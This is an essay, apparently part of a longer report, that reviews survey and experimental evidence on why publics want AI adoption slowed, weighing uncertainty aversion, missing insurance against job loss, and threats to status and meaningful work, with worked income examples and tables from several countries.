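In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed 76 people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants came from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. Some rated the risk of dying from each activity or technology, and others rated its benefits to society. Everyone then said how much safer each one needed to be, or how much riskier it could acceptably be, and scored it on nine characteristics, such as how new and how controllable the danger was.

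The nine characteristics fell into two groups. People feared hazards high in "dread risk" at a gut level and thought them likely to be catastrophic and fatal. Hazards high in "unknown risk" were new, involuntary and slow to show their effects, and neither scientists nor the people exposed seemed to understand them fully. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) brought the approach to policymakers and warned that well-meant policies may fail if officials don't understand how the public thinks about hazards.

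A repeat of the 1978 study gives little support for the idea that people fear what they don't understand, even though the "unknown" group of risks resembles Ellsberg's mystery urn. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, put the same questions to 75 US adults online in 2013. People ranked the 30 risks in nearly the same order as in 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. Dread had become more influential. A few of the average ratings show how weakly fear was linked to ignorance.

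| Hazard | Perceived risk of death (least risky item = 10) | How little the people exposed know about the risk (1–7) | Dread (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Smoking | 56 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Vaccinations | 20 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Food colouring | 17 | 5.0 | 2.1 |

Participants thought people knew least about the risks of food colouring, yet rated it among the least dangerous items. Across the average ratings of all 30 items, perceived risk correlates at about 0.7 with dread and about −0.6 with how little the people exposed know. Part of the reason is that participants were judging the chance of death, and some of the deadliest items, such as guns and cigarettes, are very familiar. Participants also believed that scientists understood the risks of nearly all 30 items well. The list therefore contains hardly anything as uncertain as AI, so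 unknown odds could still matter more for a new technology.

People may also tolerate something they consider dangerous. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated handguns the riskiest item of all, yet on average judged their current level of risk about acceptable. In 1978, people accepted somewhat higher risks from more beneficial technologies, but this link did not reappear in 2013. The share of judgements that an item should be safer also fell from 50% to 26%, perhaps because many of the hazards had become safer or because the 1978 volunteers from Oregon had stricter standards than the wider public.

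A more basic limit is that these studies compare hazards with each other. They help explain why nuclear power frightens people more than X-rays do, but they are much less useful for explaining why two neighbours disagree about the same technology, which is the puzzle with AI.

### Unpredictability and support for AI rules

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published in July, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) do compare people, and they asked respondents how predictable they thought AI was. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in seven countries. The survey included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, came from either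 the government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

The proposal's aim mattered most, with roughly four times the effect of either other feature. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. This figure understates the preference because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When one aimed at safety and the other at innovation, the results imply that people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. The preference was similar in all three areas of use.

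The countries differed widely. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people would choose a proposal.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
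| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

In India and China, the preference for safety is too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people there put more weight on economic growth. China was also the country most inclined to see AI as an opportunity.

Even proposals that aimed at innovation scored above the midpoint of the seven-point scale when people rated them one by one, so choosing safety did not mean rejecting innovation. The experiment also never mentioned speed. Someone could want strong rules to protect against AI's harms and be content for companies to develop it as fast as they can within those rules.

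Before seeing any proposals, people rated how predictable AI's consequences for society were. Those who found them unpredictable preferred safety more strongly than those who found them predictable, as Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted in their preregistered plans. People who saw AI as a risk to society, and people who expected it to affect them badly, also preferred safety more strongly.

This fits uncertainty aversion, but it is a correlation. The experiment randomly varied the features of the proposals, so it can show that a safety aim makes people more likely to choose a proposal. It did not vary how unpredictable AI seemed to them, and people who found AI unpredictable also differed from others in other ways. They had less confidence in technology companies (a correlation of −0.27) and in their government (−0.25), and they were more likely to see AI as a risk (0.21). Any of these differences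 could be why they want safety. The belief could also result from their attitude, if people who already dislike AI are quicker to call it unpredictable.

In the same data, however, people who found AI more unpredictable were slightly less likely to agree that it needs regulation at all, with a correlation of −0.07. That figure pools seven very different countries and is close to zero, but if not knowing the odds were a strong reason for wanting AI regulated, the correlation should be clearly positive.

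Elites had a weaker preference for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The effect of a safety aim was 8.5 points smaller among the elites, who also favoured government over technology firms more strongly. In terms of Fernandez and Rodrik's model, elites may be like the 40 workers who already know they will gain, or they may be better able to absorb a loss. The gap may also partly reflect where the elites live. India and China, where people cared least about safety, had the largest shares of high earners in the survey, at 48% and 35%, compared with 13% in Germany and the United States. The comparison was exploratory and not part of the registered plan.

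To find out whether not knowing the odds makes people cautious, researchers would have to randomly assign who is told them. They could tell half the participants that experts put the chance of AI creating more jobs than it destroys at 60%, and the other half that experts' estimates range from 40% to 80%. If both groups' best guess was 60%, lower support for rapid adoption in the second group would be due to not knowing the odds.

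## The case that people lack protection against loss

A person who loses her job but still receives most of her old salary can keep her home and wait for work that suits her. Without that income, she may have to take the first job she finds. On this account, people want AI slowed because they could not cope financially if they lost out, even if they tolerate risk well and think the odds are in their favour. Compensation would make them more willing to accept rapid change without changing their tolerance for risk or their forecasts.

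The idea is much older than AI. In *Economic Insecurity in the Industry 4.0*, Funke describes modern welfare states as a response to the social disruption of industrialisation, and argues that they matter again now that automation threatens the middle class.

### How insurance changes the choice

Take a worker who earns $50,000 a year and has the same logarithmic utility as the person in the earlier examples. Her employer wants to adopt an AI system. There is an 80% chance that the system makes her more productive and her pay rises to $65,000, and a 20% chance that she loses her job and gets by on $10,000. Her average income would be $54,000, $4,000 more than she has now. But because she dislikes risk, she values this prospect only as much as a certain income of about $44,700. That is less than she earns now, so she opposes the change.

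Now suppose the government pays $20,000 a year to everyone who loses a job this way, and raises the money by taxing each worker who keeps a job $5,000. Averaged over all workers, the tax raises $4,000 per person (80% of $5,000), which equals the cost of the benefit (20% of $20,000).

| Option | Income if she keeps her job (80%) | Income if she loses it (20%) | Average | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
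| No change | $50,000 | n/a | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| AI system, no insurance | $65,000 | $10,000 | $54,000 | about $44,700 |
| AI system with insurance | $60,000 | $30,000 | $54,000 | about $52,200 |

The insurance narrows the range of outcomes without changing her average income of $54,000, and that is enough for her to support the system. With a $20,000 benefit, funded by a tax that just covers its cost, she accepts up to about a 24% chance of losing her job, compared with about 14% without insurance.

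A loss-averse colleague is harder to persuade. If he considers only gains and losses from his present $50,000, and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, he firmly opposes the change without insurance. With insurance, he is indifferent, because an 80% chance of gaining $10,000 is offset by a 20% chance of losing $20,000, which feels to him like losing $40,000. He would need a somewhat larger benefit to support the change.

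This kind of insurance works best when few workers lose their jobs. If 40% did, each remaining worker would have to pay about $13,300 to fund the same benefit, which would use up most of the $15,000 raise. The government could tax the companies' profits instead, but workers would have to trust the winners to keep paying. Fernandez and Rodrik give them reason to doubt that the winners would.

### Countries with stronger safety nets

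If the account is right, people in countries with generous welfare states should accept new technology more readily. The broadest comparison, based on surveys from the early 2010s in more than 50 countries, found that they tended to do so. It combined each person's answers about technology into an index and related the index to national figures such as social spending and unemployment protection. It also included people's education, income and trust in politics, and how routine their work was.

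The insurance argument predicts this result, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Most people already liked technology, with a median score of 5.8 on a version of the index that ran from 1 to 7.4, so benefits had limited room to make a difference. The surveys predate ChatGPT by about a decade, and they measured views of technology in general, which may have little to do with how fast people want companies to adopt AI. Countries with generous benefits also differ from others in their history and institutions, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

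Funke's study deals more directly with jobs. It matches data on unemployment benefits in 15 welfare states with the answers of more than 40,000 people in three rounds of an OECD survey, and adjusts for how easily machines could do the work in each person's occupation. In countries where benefits depend on previous earnings, people saw automation as less of a threat to their economic security when benefits were higher.

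People felt more threatened in countries that pay everyone the same flat benefit. The difference was especially large among higher earners, even those in occupations with a fairly low risk of automation. The insurance argument can explain this, because a flat payment of $20,000 replaces half of a $40,000 salary but only a fifth of a $100,000 one. Funke adds that higher earners have the most status to lose.

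But Funke measures the threat people perceive, which unemployment benefits are meant to reduce. An insured worker can correctly say that automation threatens her finances less and still want it to happen slowly.

Jared Bernstein, an economist who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, applies the argument to the United States in *AI and Jobs* (May 2026). He says Americans are so much more negative about AI than people in other advanced economies because American workers "operate without a net". People who expect their government to shield them from most of the harm a technology could do will worry about it less. The argument can hold without mass unemployment. Bernstein sees only weak links so far, at best, between the use of AI at work and poor hiring, but thinks Americans have good reason to want insurance anyway.

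Bernstein has evidence for parts of this. He bases the contrast between countries on a Stanford University report on international opinion. He also cites research in which people were more likely to take an entrepreneurial risk if they were confident that social policy would support them if it failed. He makes his own inference in extending this from entrepreneurs to workers facing AI. But a person who starts a business has chosen the risk and keeps the profits, while most employees have no say in whether their employer adopts AI and may get none of the gains.

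Bernstein also gives reasons for Americans' fear of AI that have little to do with insurance. Share prices rise when American executives announce layoffs, AI companies spend heavily on political influence, and in his view nobody can trust the Trump administration to protect workers. He adds that many households already struggle to pay their bills, which does fit the insurance argument, because a family without savings suffers most when a salary stops. Since Bernstein thinks Americans have both a weaker safety net and less reason to trust their government, we can't tell from a comparison with other countries which of the two makes them more fearful.

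People with a weak safety net do not always fear AI. China's public social spending is about 10% of GDP, less than half the OECD average, according to The Korea Times' *China's biggest weakness on AI* (2026). Yet in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, Chinese respondents were the most inclined to see AI as an opportunity.

### Who feels insecure

Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll in which 53% of Americans worried that they or someone in their household could lose a job to AI, and 37% were not worried at all. The worry varied little by age, gender or education.

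High earners also fear losing their jobs to AI. They were the least nervous about AI in a 2026 Ipsos survey, yet more than a third of people at every income level feared losing their job to it. S&P Global (2026), which surveyed internet users in China, India, South Korea and the United States, found that age mattered most to how threatened people felt, and found no evidence that household income was related. About two in three respondents in India and South Korea agreed that AI could replace their jobs. In India, 32% agreed strongly, more than double the share in any of the other three countries.

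For its 2024 Risks that Matter survey, the OECD asked more than 27,000 people in 27 countries how likely it was that an AI tool such as ChatGPT would take over their job or job opportunities within five years. About 35% thought it likely or very likely, and the share hardly differed between people with low, medium and high levels of education. It was around 20% in Austria and Estonia and more than 50% in South Korea and Turkey.

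These questions measure how likely people think job loss is, while the insurance argument is about how badly it would hurt them. The figures therefore may not count against the argument, even though people with high incomes usually have savings and should have less to fear. High earners also have larger mortgages and larger salaries to lose, which may offset the security of their savings. A poll that asked people how many months they could manage without their pay, and then asked about the speed of AI, would be more useful than another question about how likely job loss is.

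Workers with more education are more likely to expect AI to benefit them. In Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), a June poll of 1,533 Americans for the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative, nearly half of workers with a college degree believed AI would help them and improve their job, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less. Unemployed workers were more likely than others to feel that AI was already harming their line of work.

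That gap limits what insurance can do. The worker in the example accepted a 20% chance of losing her job because she had an 80% chance of a raise. If she expected no raise, she would reject the AI system unless the benefit replaced her whole salary, and even then she would have no reason to want it. Many workers without a degree may be in that position. They would need a share of the gains from AI as well as protection against the losses.

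### What protection people ask for

Workers whose jobs are more exposed to automation, meaning that a machine could do more of their tasks, tend to want more help from the government, though the effect is small. In the 2016 European Social Survey, which covered 21 countries, workers whose exposure was one standard deviation higher were 2.4 percentage points more likely to support measures to reduce income differences. Income and political views mattered much more. A difference of one standard deviation changed support by about 10 points for income and 17 points for political views.

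More exposed workers were also less likely to support government spending more on education and training for the unemployed at the cost of lower unemployment benefit. Support fell by about 4 points for each standard deviation of exposure, although another measure of exposure, which rates whole occupations instead of tasks, showed no clear link. The survey question's wording probably matters, because people who may soon lose their jobs would be giving up money they would need at once for skills that would help them later. Exposure had no consistent relationship with support for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

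The table uses data from the OECD's 2024 survey, which covers fear of AI directly. It compares people who thought AI would probably take their job with people who thought it would not, holding education, income, job security, sex and age constant. A robot tax is a tax on companies that replace workers with machines.

| Policy to introduce or expand | Support among those who expect AI to take their job | Support among those who do not |
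|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | about 60% | about 47% |
| Basic income | about 55% | about 50% |
| Unemployment benefits | about half | slightly lower |
| Adult training | about 53% | over 60% |

People who fear AI more are thus only slightly more supportive of unemployment benefits, the standard form of insurance against losing a job. The difference is largest for the robot tax, which would discourage companies from automating.

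Training is less popular among people who expect to need it than among those who don't. This may explain why it does so well in surveys of the general public. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, offered respondents in Australia, Canada, the UK and the United States eight policies, and retraining came first. It also came first by a wide margin, across party lines, in a later survey of 6,000 Americans and Canadians, according to Northeastern University. For voters who feel safe, retraining is a way to help other people. It also appeals to voters who think too many people live on benefits they don't deserve. The OECD survey found that this group was more favourable to training and robot taxes and less favourable to unemployment benefits and basic income.

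Some evidence shows worried workers turning away from training, but Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner surveyed 1,035 Australians and found that those concerned about displacement supported investment in education and training, along with a basic income and taxes on technology companies. The European question made respondents choose, and people are freer to support everything when a survey doesn't require that.

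Americans strongly prefer work to payments. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that they would rather have a jobs guarantee, under which the state offers work to anyone who can't find it, than a basic income. When asked who should own robots and AI systems, the largest group said every citizen should own an equal share, and even more people wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Trump voters were somewhat keener on private ownership than other voters, but more of them favoured broad sharing than private ownership.

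### Would protection raise acceptance?

People who want protection from AI will not necessarily accept more AI once they are protected. A worker may ask for higher unemployment benefits because she thinks nobody will stop AI, and still vote to slow it down if she gets the chance. Most of the surveys ask which policies people want, but not whether they would welcome faster adoption if they got those policies.

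No panel or quasi-experimental study appears to have tested whether protection against loss changes people's views on AI. The existing evidence compares different people or different countries, so other explanations remain possible. A panel study would follow the same people as they gained or lost protection and record whether their views changed. A quasi-experimental study might compare a region that raised its unemployment benefits with a similar region that didn't. Governments change benefit rules often enough to make such a comparison possible.

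The experiment in which Magistro and colleagues asked about the eight policies comes closer, because it randomly varied who gains and who loses from automation. In March 2022 they asked 8,033 people about a manufacturer introducing a new computer-based technology. One group read only about the costs, including 150 lost jobs. A second read that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices could fall, but saw no figures. A third saw tables of specific changes in jobs, wages and prices.

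People who read only about the costs rated the fairness of the company's decision 3.23 on average on a five-point scale. Those who read about gains and losses without figures rated it 3.68, and those who saw the figures rated it 3.37. The second group may have imagined larger benefits than the third group saw, since its tables showed an average net loss of 33 jobs and a 25% pay cut for the low-skilled workers who remained.

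Prices had the largest effect. Respondents rated the decision 3.52 for fairness when the product became 50% cheaper, and 3.19 when the price stayed the same. A lower price compensates people slightly, and unlike unemployment benefits, it reaches everyone who buys the product. Respondents also reacted to cuts in low-skilled workers' wages but not to rises in high-skilled workers' wages. This pattern is consistent with loss aversion on other people's behalf.

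These results suggest that people judge automation more kindly when the public shares in the gains. But neither the company nor the government offered the displaced workers severance pay, retraining or any other help in any version, so the experiment can't show whether compensating them would make a difference. Rating a decision as fair is also a weaker endorsement than wanting more companies to make it. What people read about the costs and benefits of automation had no effect on which of the eight policies they preferred. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, later compared generative AI with offshoring, again by varying jobs and prices.

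The OECD survey gives some indirect support to the insurance argument. In countries that spend more on social programmes, people who feared losing their job to AI were less likely to want higher unemployment benefits or a basic income, possibly because existing protection meets part of their need. In the European data, too, more exposed workers were keener on new social programmes where the welfare state was small.

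Support for robot taxes doesn't fit the pattern. People who feared for their jobs supported them just as strongly in countries with high social spending as in those with low spending. A robot tax makes automation more expensive, so if workers wanted AI slowed only because they lacked insurance, those with better insurance should have supported the tax less. Some may want the revenue to pay for benefits, but they may also want to keep the work itself because it gives them something benefits can't replace. Bernstein, who calls for wage insurance and stronger unemployment benefits, also writes that in the long term people want "the dignity of a job".

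## The case that status and the meaning of work are at stake

Suppose an AI system takes over an accountant's job and the government pays her old salary for the rest of her life. The payment replaces her income, but not the respect of clients, the company of colleagues or the sense of being useful that her job may also have given her. People in her position may want AI slowed because they expect to lose standing or purpose as well as income, so money alone would not win them over.

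Many Americans see work as more than a source of pay. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent US poll in which 67% said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

### Why growth cannot raise everyone's rank

Subjective social status is where a person believes they stand in society. It depends on income, education and occupation, and on what the society admires. Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The Politics of Social Status*, argue that hard work alone once earned people respect, but that skill and entrepreneurship now count for more. A man whose job and pay have not changed could therefore feel that his status has fallen.

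Researchers usually measure status by asking people to place themselves on a ladder with ten rungs. The International Social Survey Programme, which puts the same questions to people in different countries, has included this one in many rounds since 1987. People tend to give similar answers when asked again. But a country's average rises and falls with its economy, among other things, so Gidron and Hall track a group's status over time by comparing its average with the national one.

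Economic growth can make everyone richer, but it can't raise everyone's rank in the income distribution. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 in a town of 100 people, 50 of whom earn less than she does. If AI raises everyone's pay by 20%, she earns $60,000 and still has 50 people below her. If it raises her pay by only 10% and lifts 20 of those 50 people above her new salary of $55,000, she has only 30 people below her. She should welcome the second outcome if she cares only about income, but she will oppose it if she cares enough about her rank.

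Higher education can have the same effect. In a conference paper, Gidron and Hall (2017) find that people with relatively little income or education are more likely to feel marginalised in countries where more people go on to higher education.

Respect is less scarce than rank because a society has more than one way of ranking people. Jacobs (2026) points out in *What is Work For?* that skilled tradespeople and administrative staff often take pride in practical skill and self-reliance, whatever people in other occupations think of them. AI could still hurt these workers by making their skills less rare.

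### Earlier automation and the populist right

Most research on status and technological change is about how people vote, not what they think of technology. Researchers want to explain why many workers who lose from automation have turned to the populist right, even though left-wing parties usually offer more compensation. Populist right parties describe politics as a conflict between an honest people and a corrupt elite, and they appeal to national identity.

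Gidron and Hall found that among voters in 15 countries in 2009, those lower on the status ladder were more likely to have voted for the populist right. The predicted chance was about 6% for people of medium-high status and about 11% for people of medium-low status, even after they controlled for occupation, education, income and employment. In a 2013 survey covering 21 countries, people lower on the ladder were also more likely to want limits on foreign imports. The import question is their closest measure of acceptance of economic change.

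Gidron and Hall also checked whether status had fallen among the men who were turning to these parties. In ten of 12 countries, the status of men aged 30 to 65 without a college education was lower relative to the national average around 2014 than it had been around 1990. In an article for the LSE, they call these declines modest but very consistent. Technology is only one possible cause. Secure factory jobs disappeared over the same period, but women also gained status relative to men in nine of the 12 countries, and some men may have felt this as a loss. The surveys covered different people each time, so they can't show whether individual men changed their vote after their status fell.

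Im, Mayer and colleagues asked in 2019 whether the "losers of automation" were a reservoir of votes for the radical right. Jacobs cites their paper among several that link automation to support for anti-establishment parties. But a link between automation risk and votes does not show whether these workers are motivated by fear for their income, their status or both.

Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, tried to separate the two by studying routine workers, whose repetitive tasks are easy to write down as rules for a machine. Their occupations are shrinking, but mainly because few new workers join them. Im and Komp-Leukkunen (2021), in *Automation and Public Support for Workfare*, explain that only a minority of the people already in these jobs become unemployed. Most keep their jobs, but the standing of their occupation falls as demand shifts to other kinds of work.

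Kurer used surveys that followed the same people over time in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Staying in a routine job raised support for conservative and right-wing populist parties, and that support faded as soon as voters left routine work. Workers who lost their jobs responded with economic demands instead. If hardship drove the populist vote, these workers should have moved furthest towards it. Kurer estimated cause and effect with a marginal structural model. The model reweights the data so that people who stayed and people who left have similar histories up to that point, but it can't balance differences that the surveys didn't record.

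Concerns about income could partly explain his result. He treats staying in a shrinking occupation as a sign that a worker fears social decline, but she may also fear losing her pay next year.

Income and status are also hard to separate because income is itself a source of rank. *Who is left behind?* measures people's incomes relative to those of others. It finds that a fall in this relative position, rather than a worsening of a person's own finances, is the main economic reason for supporting the populist radical right. The worker in the example above, who got a 10% raise but was overtaken by 20 people, would count as having lost ground on this measure.

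Neither income nor status explains most of the right-wing populist vote. According to Equitable Growth's *Countering right-wing populism* (2025), the most detailed studies consistently find that economic insecurity accounts for only a modest share of it. Gidron and Hall's estimates imply that nearly nine in ten voters of medium-low status chose another party.

A fall in status seems to matter more for far-right support than a rise. According to PoliSciData's summary of *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* (2025), moving down the social scale was associated with more support for the far right, while moving up had little or no detectable effect. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* likewise describes the core supporters as people who feel they have something to lose, not necessarily those at the bottom.

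This looks like loss aversion applied to rank, which could make a disruptive technology unpopular even if nobody's income falls. If AI moves 50 people up ten places and 50 people down ten, the gains and losses in rank cancel out. But if people feel a fall twice as strongly as a rise, the group will be less happy overall.

### Why insecure workers may be hard on the unemployed

People who fear losing status may try to distance themselves from people of lower status. Im and Komp-Leukkunen tested this idea by studying attitudes to workfare, which makes unemployment benefits depend on conditions such as accepting a lower-paid job. A worker whose job is insecure and who cares only about her income should oppose strict conditions, because she may soon have to meet them. If she worries about her status, she may support them to show that she is not like people who live on benefits.

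The researchers used answers from 4,228 employed workers in 22 countries in the 2016 European Social Survey. Respondents rated how much benefit an unemployed person should lose for refusing a lower-paid job, from 1 (none) to 4 (all). Workers in more routine occupations favoured larger cuts, but the effect was small. Support differed by about 0.3 points between the most and least routine occupations in the sample, and a difference of one standard deviation in routineness moved it by only 0.04 points. After controlling for education, the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero.

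The effect was larger where unemployment had been rising. Im and Komp-Leukkunen report that workers in the most routine jobs in Spain favoured harsher treatment than those in the least routine jobs by 0.52 points, while in Poland, where unemployment had fallen, they favoured milder treatment by 0.36 points. These figures appear to leave out the model's average effect of routine work. Adding it gives a gap of about 0.8 points in Spain and almost none in Poland. Rising unemployment may well make insecure workers harsher, but there is little sign that falling unemployment makes them more lenient than other people.

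The researchers in this study did not ask about status, so they inferred that workers fear losing it. That fear would help explain an odd combination of views. In the same 2016 survey, workers more exposed to automation were less willing to see unemployment benefit cut to pay for training. They may want generous benefits for people like themselves, who have worked, and strict conditions for people they see as unwilling to work. Workers who look down on benefit claimants will find it hard to accept becoming claimants themselves, even if the benefit is generous.

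### What it would take to leave a job

Jacobs asked workers what their jobs were worth to them. In June and July 2026, the polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults, about 2,000 each in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, an AI company, supported the survey, and Jacobs works there and at the University of Oxford.

Jacobs sorted 6,224 workers into four profiles by which features of a job they rated most important. Transactional workers put pay and benefits first. Intrinsic workers most valued purpose, learning or contributing to society. Community workers most valued belonging and companionship, and status-driven workers most valued recognition. Jacobs left out people without jobs and workers who rated every feature the same or none as important.

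The survey then offered each worker a guaranteed income in return for quitting. The offer started at 60% of the person's salary and rose in steps of ten percentage points to 120%, and workers would keep benefits such as healthcare and pensions.

| Profile | Share of classified workers | Median income needed to quit, as a share of salary | Would refuse even 120% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 26% | 80% | 14% |
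| Intrinsic | 33% | 90% | 23% |
| Community | 23% | 80% | 17% |
| Status-driven | 17% | 70% | 17% |

The profiles were spread evenly across income groups. Intrinsic workers, for instance, made up 32% of those with low household incomes and 34% of those with high ones. Countries differed more, with transactional workers making up 38% of classified workers in the United States and 19% in Denmark, where the safety net is much stronger. People may care less about pay when they have less reason to worry about it, though four countries are too few to tell.

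About three-quarters of these workers value something above pay, but that figure probably overstates how much they differ from the rest. Nearly a third had tied scores, and Jacobs broke ties in favour of whichever motive was rarer at that score. As a result, people who rated pay and purpose equally highly often ended up in a non-monetary profile.

One in five workers surveyed would keep their job even if offered 120% of their pay. The share was highest in India, at 29%, where the online sample was mostly graduates in white-collar jobs. In the other three countries it was between 16% and 18%. Some may have expected large raises, but the youngest workers, who have the most raises ahead of them, asked for the least on average.

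Jacobs interprets the offers with a formula in which the payment a worker needs to leave a job equals her salary, plus the money value of the job's other rewards, minus the value of what she would gain outside it. If a nurse earns $60,000 and her job gives her purpose and company worth $5,000 more to her than anything she would find elsewhere, she needs $65,000 to leave. But the median worker in the survey would leave for 80% of salary, or $48,000 for a $60,000 job. By the same formula, life outside the job is worth $12,000 a year more to this worker than the job's non-monetary rewards. About three-quarters would leave for full pay. Most people's answers therefore imply that a large enough income would make up for losing their job.

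Intrinsic workers were the clearest exception. They asked for 4.6 percentage points more than otherwise similar transactional workers, or about $2,750 a year on a $60,000 salary. That figure comes from counting refusers as if they would accept 120%, which understates what refusers want.

Status-driven workers asked for the least, although Jacobs had expected them, too, to ask for more than transactional workers. This may be because status depends on a person's position, which they can improve by moving to other work. Among status-driven workers, 55% said they would look for other paid work or start a business if they lost their job and received a basic income. They were also the most confident of finding another job. A guaranteed income could support them while they looked for a higher-status position, although finding one would be much harder if AI had also taken the better jobs.

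The result is also weaker than it appears from the medians. Among workers who accepted one of the offers, status-driven workers asked for 2.2 points less than otherwise similar transactional workers. Including those who refused every offer reduces the gap to 1.4 points, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

All the offers were hypothetical, so respondents gave up no money by refusing $72,000 a year. A worker who would accept the money to quit might also still resent losing the job to a machine without having a say.

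### Work values and pessimism about AI

Earlier waves of automation mostly threatened workers in routine jobs. But in Jacobs's survey, 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. AI may therefore threaten people with more status to lose.

Jacobs also asked how AI would affect the country's politics over the next decade. The table gives the answers in standard deviations, with higher figures meaning more pessimism. The last two columns show how pessimism changes when a worker's expectation that AI will replace their own job, or harm jobs in their industry, is one standard deviation higher.

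| Profile | Average pessimism | Change with expected loss of own job | Change with expected harm to industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | +0.19 | −0.08 | +0.41 |
| Intrinsic | −0.02 | −0.19 | +0.54 |
| Community | −0.03 | −0.22 | +0.51 |
| Status-driven | −0.16 | −0.30 | +0.48 |

Transactional workers were the most pessimistic. If people mainly feared losing meaning or status, the most pessimistic should have been the workers who value those things most. Transactional workers also had the highest overall concern about AI, though community- and status-driven workers worried more about their own jobs.

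In all four profiles, workers who thought AI would replace their own job were less pessimistic about politics. Many of them seem to be enthusiastic about AI. Among workers who expected to be replaced, 44% to 54% of those in the three non-monetary profiles thought AI would be good for the number of jobs in their industry, compared with 23% of transactional workers.

Expected harm to the industry does fit the argument about status and meaning. Workers in every profile were more pessimistic if they expected more harm, and pessimism rose more steeply among those who valued something other than pay. But the questions about AI's effects on industry and on politics were similar, so people who dislike AI may simply have given low ratings to both. Jacobs replies that this would not explain why the profiles differ. In a separate set of British questions, workers who expected harm to their industry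 were also more likely to call the political and economic system rigged, but the profiles did not differ reliably.

Fear of AI was not reliably associated with more support for right-wing populists in any profile, so the pattern from earlier automation did not clearly carry over to voting either. All these results are correlations from a single survey, so they do not establish which way the influence runs. A person who already distrusts politics may expect AI to make it worse, and a frustrating job may lead someone to care only about the pay.

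### What a basic income could replace

Evidence on people who already live without paid work shows more directly what money can do. Chan and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, reviewed studies of the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and others. They left out basic income trials, so their conclusions about basic income rest on comparisons with these groups.

Money prevents much of the harm of losing a job. In one Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain predicted wellbeing better than anything else, although status, a structured day and a shared purpose also mattered. Plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets. A basic income large enough to live on would relieve financial strain and give people time for other sources of purpose. Older adults who volunteer for as little as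 an hour or two a week tend to have better health and greater life satisfaction.

But income support does not remove all the harm. In Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, losing a job in a plant closure raised workers' risk of death by 79% that year, and their risk was still 11% higher 20 years later.

The best evidence that status matters in its own right comes from unemployed people who reach retirement age. In a German study, their life satisfaction rose significantly when they became "retired" and were no longer expected to work, although their income and daily routine hardly changed.

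Studies of lottery winners are weaker evidence than they seem that people value work for more than money. Chan and colleagues draw that conclusion from American and Swedish studies in which between 85% and 89% of winners kept working. But these winners had both the prize and a salary, while Jacobs's respondents had to give up their job to get the payment. The average prize in the Swedish study, just under $400,000, also would not replace a lifetime's earnings. The American winners who kept working are stronger evidence, because they had won $5.2 million on average.

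Whether people chose to stop working also matters. Most retirees are satisfied with their lives, but the 20% to 30% who feel they were forced out do worse, much like the unemployed. A basic income paid after a layoff would not change the fact that the worker didn't choose to leave.

A universal payment would not restore the rank of workers who lose their jobs to AI either. Suppose two neighbours each earn $50,000 and one loses her job to AI. If everyone receives $20,000 a year, she has $20,000 and he has $70,000, less any tax he pays to fund the scheme. Even if the payment matched her old salary, he could still think less of her for not working.

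How much less others think of someone who is out of work may depend on how many other people are too. Chan and colleagues report from a British study that unemployment hurts people less when their partner or many others in their region are also unemployed. A basic income might therefore protect people's dignity fairly well once AI had replaced most jobs, but less well in the years before, when people who had lost their jobs would still live among neighbours who had kept theirs.

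## The case that trust decides, tested across countries

Compensation reassures a worker only if she believes she will get it. The worker in the earlier example came to support her employer's AI system once the government insured her against losing her job. Suppose she is certain she will pay the tax that funds this insurance but unsure she will receive the benefit. She will then support the system only if she is at least 80% confident that the government will pay.

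People also have to take the safety of AI on trust, because few can check it themselves. Suppose a woman expects AI to raise her income by $5,000 a year if regulators keep it under control, and to cut it by $5,000 if they don't. If she gives them an 80% chance of succeeding, she expects to gain $3,000 a year on average, but if she gives them a 30% chance, she expects to lose $2,000. Her neighbour could have the same job, savings and tolerance for risk, and still disagree with her about AI because he trusts the regulators less.

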